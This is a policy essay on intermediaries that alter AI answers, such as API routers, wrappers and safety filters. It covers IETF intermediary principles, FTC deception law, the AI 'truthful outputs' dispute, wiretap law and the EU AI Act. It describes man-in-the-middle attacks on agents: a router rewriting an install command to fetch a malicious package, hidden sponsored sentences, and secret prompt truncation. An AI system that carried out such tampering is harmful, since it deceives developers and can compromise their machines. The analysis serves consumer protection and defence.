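AI filters make the same kind of mistake. Claude Fable 5's classifiers, for example, flagged harmless programming requests. Model developers also share Bellovin's interest in finding faults, as Moonshot did when other companies ran its Kimi models badly.

Another condition required the reader to address the intermediary explicitly. NebuAd would have failed it, since no customer chose to send traffic to it. An API router passes because the developer enters its address. However, Floyd and Daigle allowed further intermediaries behind the first one, so a chain of resellers unknown to the developer could also pass. The developer would have to rely on the notice condition to learn about them.

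The IETF's *Open Pluggable Edge Services (OPES) Treatment of IAB Considerations* (2004) later described how the framework addressed all nine of the board's conditions.

### A safety filter, a promotion and a rewritten command

A school might give pupils a chatbot through a gateway that removes instructions for self-harm from the model's answers and displays a notice when it does. The school, as the customer, would have authorised the filter, the pupils could see when it acted, and the provider could learn about it from the contract.

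The access condition is harder to apply to a school filter, because a filter that pupils could switch off would be useless. Floyd and Daigle were thinking of people who choose a virus scanner for themselves and may want to overrule it, whereas a pupil is under someone else's authority. Letting pupils report a wrongly blocked answer to a teacher would serve much of the same purpose.

The conditions don't restrict a provider that filters its own model. Floyd and Daigle wrote that a website may choose which page to send however it likes, even by tossing a coin. By that reasoning, Anthropic needed nobody's permission for its short-lived plan to secretly weaken some of Fable 5's answers. Researchers still objected, with good reason, so users sometimes need to be told when the source of an answer alters it, as well as when an intermediary does.

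Suppose a router takes an answer about storing customer records and adds a sentence recommending a paid database. The developer has not agreed to this, but the consent condition requires permission from only one side, so a provider that shared the advertising income could authorise the sentence by itself. The developer would then depend on notice, but a clause in the router's terms would not identify which sentence the router had added.

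The developer could ask the provider directly for an unedited answer but would get a newly generated one. Floyd and Daigle saw the same difficulty with pages that change on each request. The router could solve this by keeping the provider's original answer and supplying it when asked.

A router that changes one letter of `npm install lodash` to fetch a malicious package fails all three tests. An employer's gateway might rewrite the same command to fetch lodash from the company's own store of checked packages. The employer's permission makes this rewrite acceptable, and the agent can display both versions of the command. Software that only compares the command sent with the command received cannot distinguish the two rewrites.

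Notice of a change also has to come earlier for a command than for a page. Floyd and Daigle pointed out that readers who learn of a change can veto it by throwing the page away. A developer can't veto a command this way once it has run, so the agent has to learn of the change before running the command and, unless the developer has already approved that kind of change, wait for the developer's answer.

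### Whether a wrapper is the author of its answers

The comparison with internet providers assumes that there is an original to alter, such as a page that a newspaper writes for a reader and a company in the middle changes. But a recipe app that runs on somebody else's model writes the instructions, picks the model and pays for the answer, and the reader never asked the model's provider for anything. The model's raw output resembles a report that a newspaper buys from a news agency. The newspaper may cut, rewrite or discard that report before publishing anything under its own name, and nobody would call this tampering.

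American free-speech law partly supports this objection. The ACLU (2026) told the FTC that the First Amendment protects some uses of AI models as speech or editing, but not others. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) argues on free-speech grounds against treating editorial choices about AI answers as deception. A political magazine that tells its chatbot to defend the magazine's views is doing what magazines have always done, and its readers probably expect it.

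The objection defeats any general duty on wrappers to pass on a model's words unchanged, but it does not settle what wrappers owe their users. Floyd and Daigle rejected a similar argument, that a website and its authorised intermediary were parts of one application and could deal with faults without involving the reader. They replied that calling them one application did not enable the website to monitor the intermediary. Similarly, calling a booking site the author of its assistant's answers does not help a traveller discover that the site told the assistant to favour certain airlines.

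Some users rely on a named model. A reseller that advertises GPT-5 has promised OpenAI's work, and can't excuse a substitute by claiming to be the author, just as a newspaper can't print its own text under a news agency's name. Other users rely on an agent to act for them. Someone who asks an AI agent to find the cheapest suitable flight is much like a client of a human travel agent. The law requires human agents to be loyal to the people they represent. It is unsettled whether a company that supplies an AI agent owes its users the same duty, but many users will assume that the agent is acting in their interest.

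A plain router has hardly any claim to authorship, because it sells a delivery service and writes none of the output itself. The comparison with internet providers therefore fits routers best. It fits wrappers only to the extent that they have led users to expect a particular model or impartial help.

### The FTC Act's ban on deception

The main question under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices, is also what a company led its customers to expect. According to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and affect what the consumer does about the product.

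A reseller that sells a small open model as GPT-5 clearly meets this test. A booking site that calls its assistant impartial while instructing it to favour airlines that pay commission probably does too. If the site makes no such claim, the FTC would have to show that reasonable customers expected impartial advice and that the commission would have mattered to them.

According to Free Press (2026), the FTC's recent AI cases concerned deceptive marketing claims. One involved DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". In July 2026, after an order from President Trump about state laws, the FTC proposed applying the deception rule to how companies design their systems.

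### The dispute over "truthful outputs"

On December 11, 2025, Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), gave the FTC 90 days to explain when federal deception law overrides state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models" (quoted in Tech Policy Press, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*).

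The FTC published its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* on July 1, 2026, more than three months late. The draft warns that a company may be deceiving consumers if it steers a system against their reasonable expectations, even to comply with a state law. Its example is Colorado's AI Act, which can make AI companies liable for discriminatory outcomes when their customers use the systems.

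Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the FTC distinguishes deliberate steering from errors caused by the technology's limits, which generally raise less concern. A company could avoid liability by disclosing its aims, but the disclosure would have to be prominent enough to change what consumers expect, and a clause in the terms of service would not be enough. Anthropic's original disclosure about Fable 5, which was deep in a long technical document, would probably have failed this standard.

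The FTC presented the proposal mainly as a response to ideological distortion, but Inside Privacy reads it as also covering other undisclosed objectives. The reasoning applies at least as well to financial objectives, since most travellers would want to know if an assistant had instructions to sell them the more expensive flight.

The FTC's draft policy statement on AI accuracy does not bind courts or companies. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) notes that the draft is not a rule and creates no new duties. The comment period closed on July 31, and the FTC appears not to have issued a final version by early December.

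The order assumes that a model has a truthful output and that state law forces the company to alter it. A web page with injected ads did have an original version, but a model's answer has no original that is independent of how the developer built the model. The law firm ZwillGen argues in *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) that the FTC misunderstands how companies build AI systems and what "accurate" means. The State Attorneys General (2026) told the FTC that models are not inherently unbiased and that removing unlawful bias is "a Feature, not a Bug". If a hiring tool ranks women lower because it learned from managers who did so, its uncorrected ranking is no more truthful than the corrected one.

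The claim that federal law overrides the state laws also looks weak. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, knew of no state AI law that makes it impossible to obey both it and the FTC Act. A company could follow Colorado's law and tell its customers so, which the FTC itself says may prevent deception. Tech Policy Press found that the FTC had hardly argued for overriding state law, but had taken a fairly aggressive view of its own power over AI models. An order meant to reduce regulation could therefore give companies a stronger reason to disclose how they steer answers.

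The order also directed the FCC to start a proceeding on a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President adopted Presidential Executive Order on a National Artificial Intelligence Policy Framework*. The FCC's chair, Brendan Carr, promised to do so, Roy (2025) reported the next day in *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*. The FCC appears not to have opened the proceeding.

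Regulatory Oversight reported that the FCC had asked, in two proceedings about wired and wireless networks, whether state AI laws obstruct communications services. In comments published by the California Attorney General, a group of states answered that overriding such laws would go far beyond the FCC's authority. The FCC has repeatedly lost in court over its power to regulate internet providers. It would have an even harder time claiming power over AI routers, which do not carry traffic as a telephone or cable company does.

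### Why wiretap law rarely applies

The federal wiretap law that threatened NebuAd gives customers little protection against a wrapper, because it does not forbid a party to a communication from recording or reading it. A traveller who types a question into a booking site's assistant is writing to the booking site, and a developer who enters a router's address is sending the request to the router. NebuAd did not have this defence because nobody was writing to it.

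State laws that require everyone's consent add less protection than they seem to, because a company that takes part in a conversation is not eavesdropping on it. The law is less clear about a company behind the wrapper. Customers have sued under California's law over chat tools supplied by outside vendors, and courts have disagreed about whether such a vendor is a separate listener or the website's tool.

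Wiretap law also covers acquiring the contents of a message, not changing them. A router that may lawfully read an answer therefore doesn't commit an interception by rewriting a sentence in it.

Criminal law covers the worst cases. The exemption for parties to a message does not protect someone who intercepts it in order to commit a crime, such as stealing the credentials in it. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, makes it a crime to knowingly send a command and so intentionally damage a computer without authorisation. A seller whose router substitutes a destructive command could break that law, whatever the router's terms of service permit. The practical difficulty is finding a seller who is anonymous and possibly in another country.

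### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 50 of the AI Act sets out the EU's transparency rules for AI. Companies that supply AI systems must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. They must also mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. Companies that use AI must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose certain AI-written texts on matters of public interest, as Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026) notes.

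These rules took effect on August 2, 2026. Systems on the market by then had until December 2 to comply with the marking rule, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret Article 50. The Commission approved their content in July, but they apply only once it formally adopts them in all EU languages.

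Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* (2026) says Article 50 is meant to ensure that people know when AI is involved. This disclosure doesn't help a customer who has paid for GPT-4o-mini but receives answers from Qwen, because the customer already knows that an AI wrote them. The required mark is much weaker than a provider's signature because it identifies text as AI-generated but need not identify the model or reveal a later edit.

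Article 25 covers companies that change somebody else's system, but only for high-risk uses such as hiring, education and credit decisions. A company takes over the provider's legal duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a firm would take on these duties by turning a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants.

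A substantial modification is a change to the system that its provider did not plan for in the original safety assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. A router that edits a few answers does not change the system itself. Most coding assistants and shopping chatbots are not high-risk anyway. Even for stand-alone high-risk systems, the amendment postponed the duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to National Law Review (2026).

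### Rules on labelling advertisements

Advertising law is more useful against hidden promotion, because it applies whether a person or a model wrote the words. The EU's E-Commerce Directive requires online advertising to be recognisable as such and to identify the business behind it. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans undisclosed paid promotion in editorial content and undisclosed paid rankings in search results. A booking assistant that lists a sponsor's flight first and conceals the commission is at serious risk of breaking these rules.

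The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to label each advertisement and name whoever paid for it. But private conversations with a chatbot don't fit well within the Act's definition of an online platform, which is a service that stores its users' material and spreads it to the public.

In the United States, the FTC treats an advertisement as deceptive if its format misleads people about its commercial nature. Its endorsement guides also require companies to disclose payments and other connections that would affect how much weight people give a recommendation. A labelled advertisement below an answer, as in ChatGPT, fits these rules far more easily than a sponsored sentence inside the answer.

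Rules on paid endorsements would not clearly have covered Copilot's tips if nobody paid for them. But a company's promotion of its own goods still counts as advertising, and the FTC could have objected that the tips seemed to come from the developers.

A shopping tool's operator may label an advertisement, but an agent could drop the label before the user sees it. The agent's maker may have received no payment for the advertisement. Labelling rules work best when one company both sells the advertising space and controls what the consumer sees.

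### Where no rule covers silent alteration

Neither the United States nor the EU has a general rule that a company passing on an AI answer must deliver it unchanged or disclose its edits. The FCC's disclosure rule applies to internet providers, not API routers.

A router operator could secretly cut the middle out of long prompts to save money, while promising customers only "access to leading models" and using the advertised model. Labelling rules wouldn't apply because no advertiser has paid the operator, and wiretap law wouldn't apply because the operator is a party to the connection. Article 50 requires no notice of the cut, and a general coding service is not high-risk. In the United States, the FTC could still argue that reasonable customers expect the model to receive their whole prompt. That is a good argument, but someone would have to discover the cuts before the FTC could make it.

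European developers have less protection than other customers because the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers only people acting outside their trade or profession. A programmer who uses the same router at work would have to rely mainly on the contract and the narrower rules against misleading advertising to businesses.

The model's provider also has few remedies. Trademark law may help if a reseller uses the provider's name to sell another model, and the provider can close an account that breaks its terms. But if the reseller uses the named model and edits its answers, the provider may have no contract with the reseller and no way to see the edited text. Website owners were in a similar position when internet providers altered their pages.

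Deception law is also difficult to apply to software agents, because it depends on what a reasonable person would have believed, and an agent may carry out an altered instruction before anyone has read it. If the alteration is not a crime, the FTC would probably have to base its case on what the router's website led the developer to expect at sign-up.
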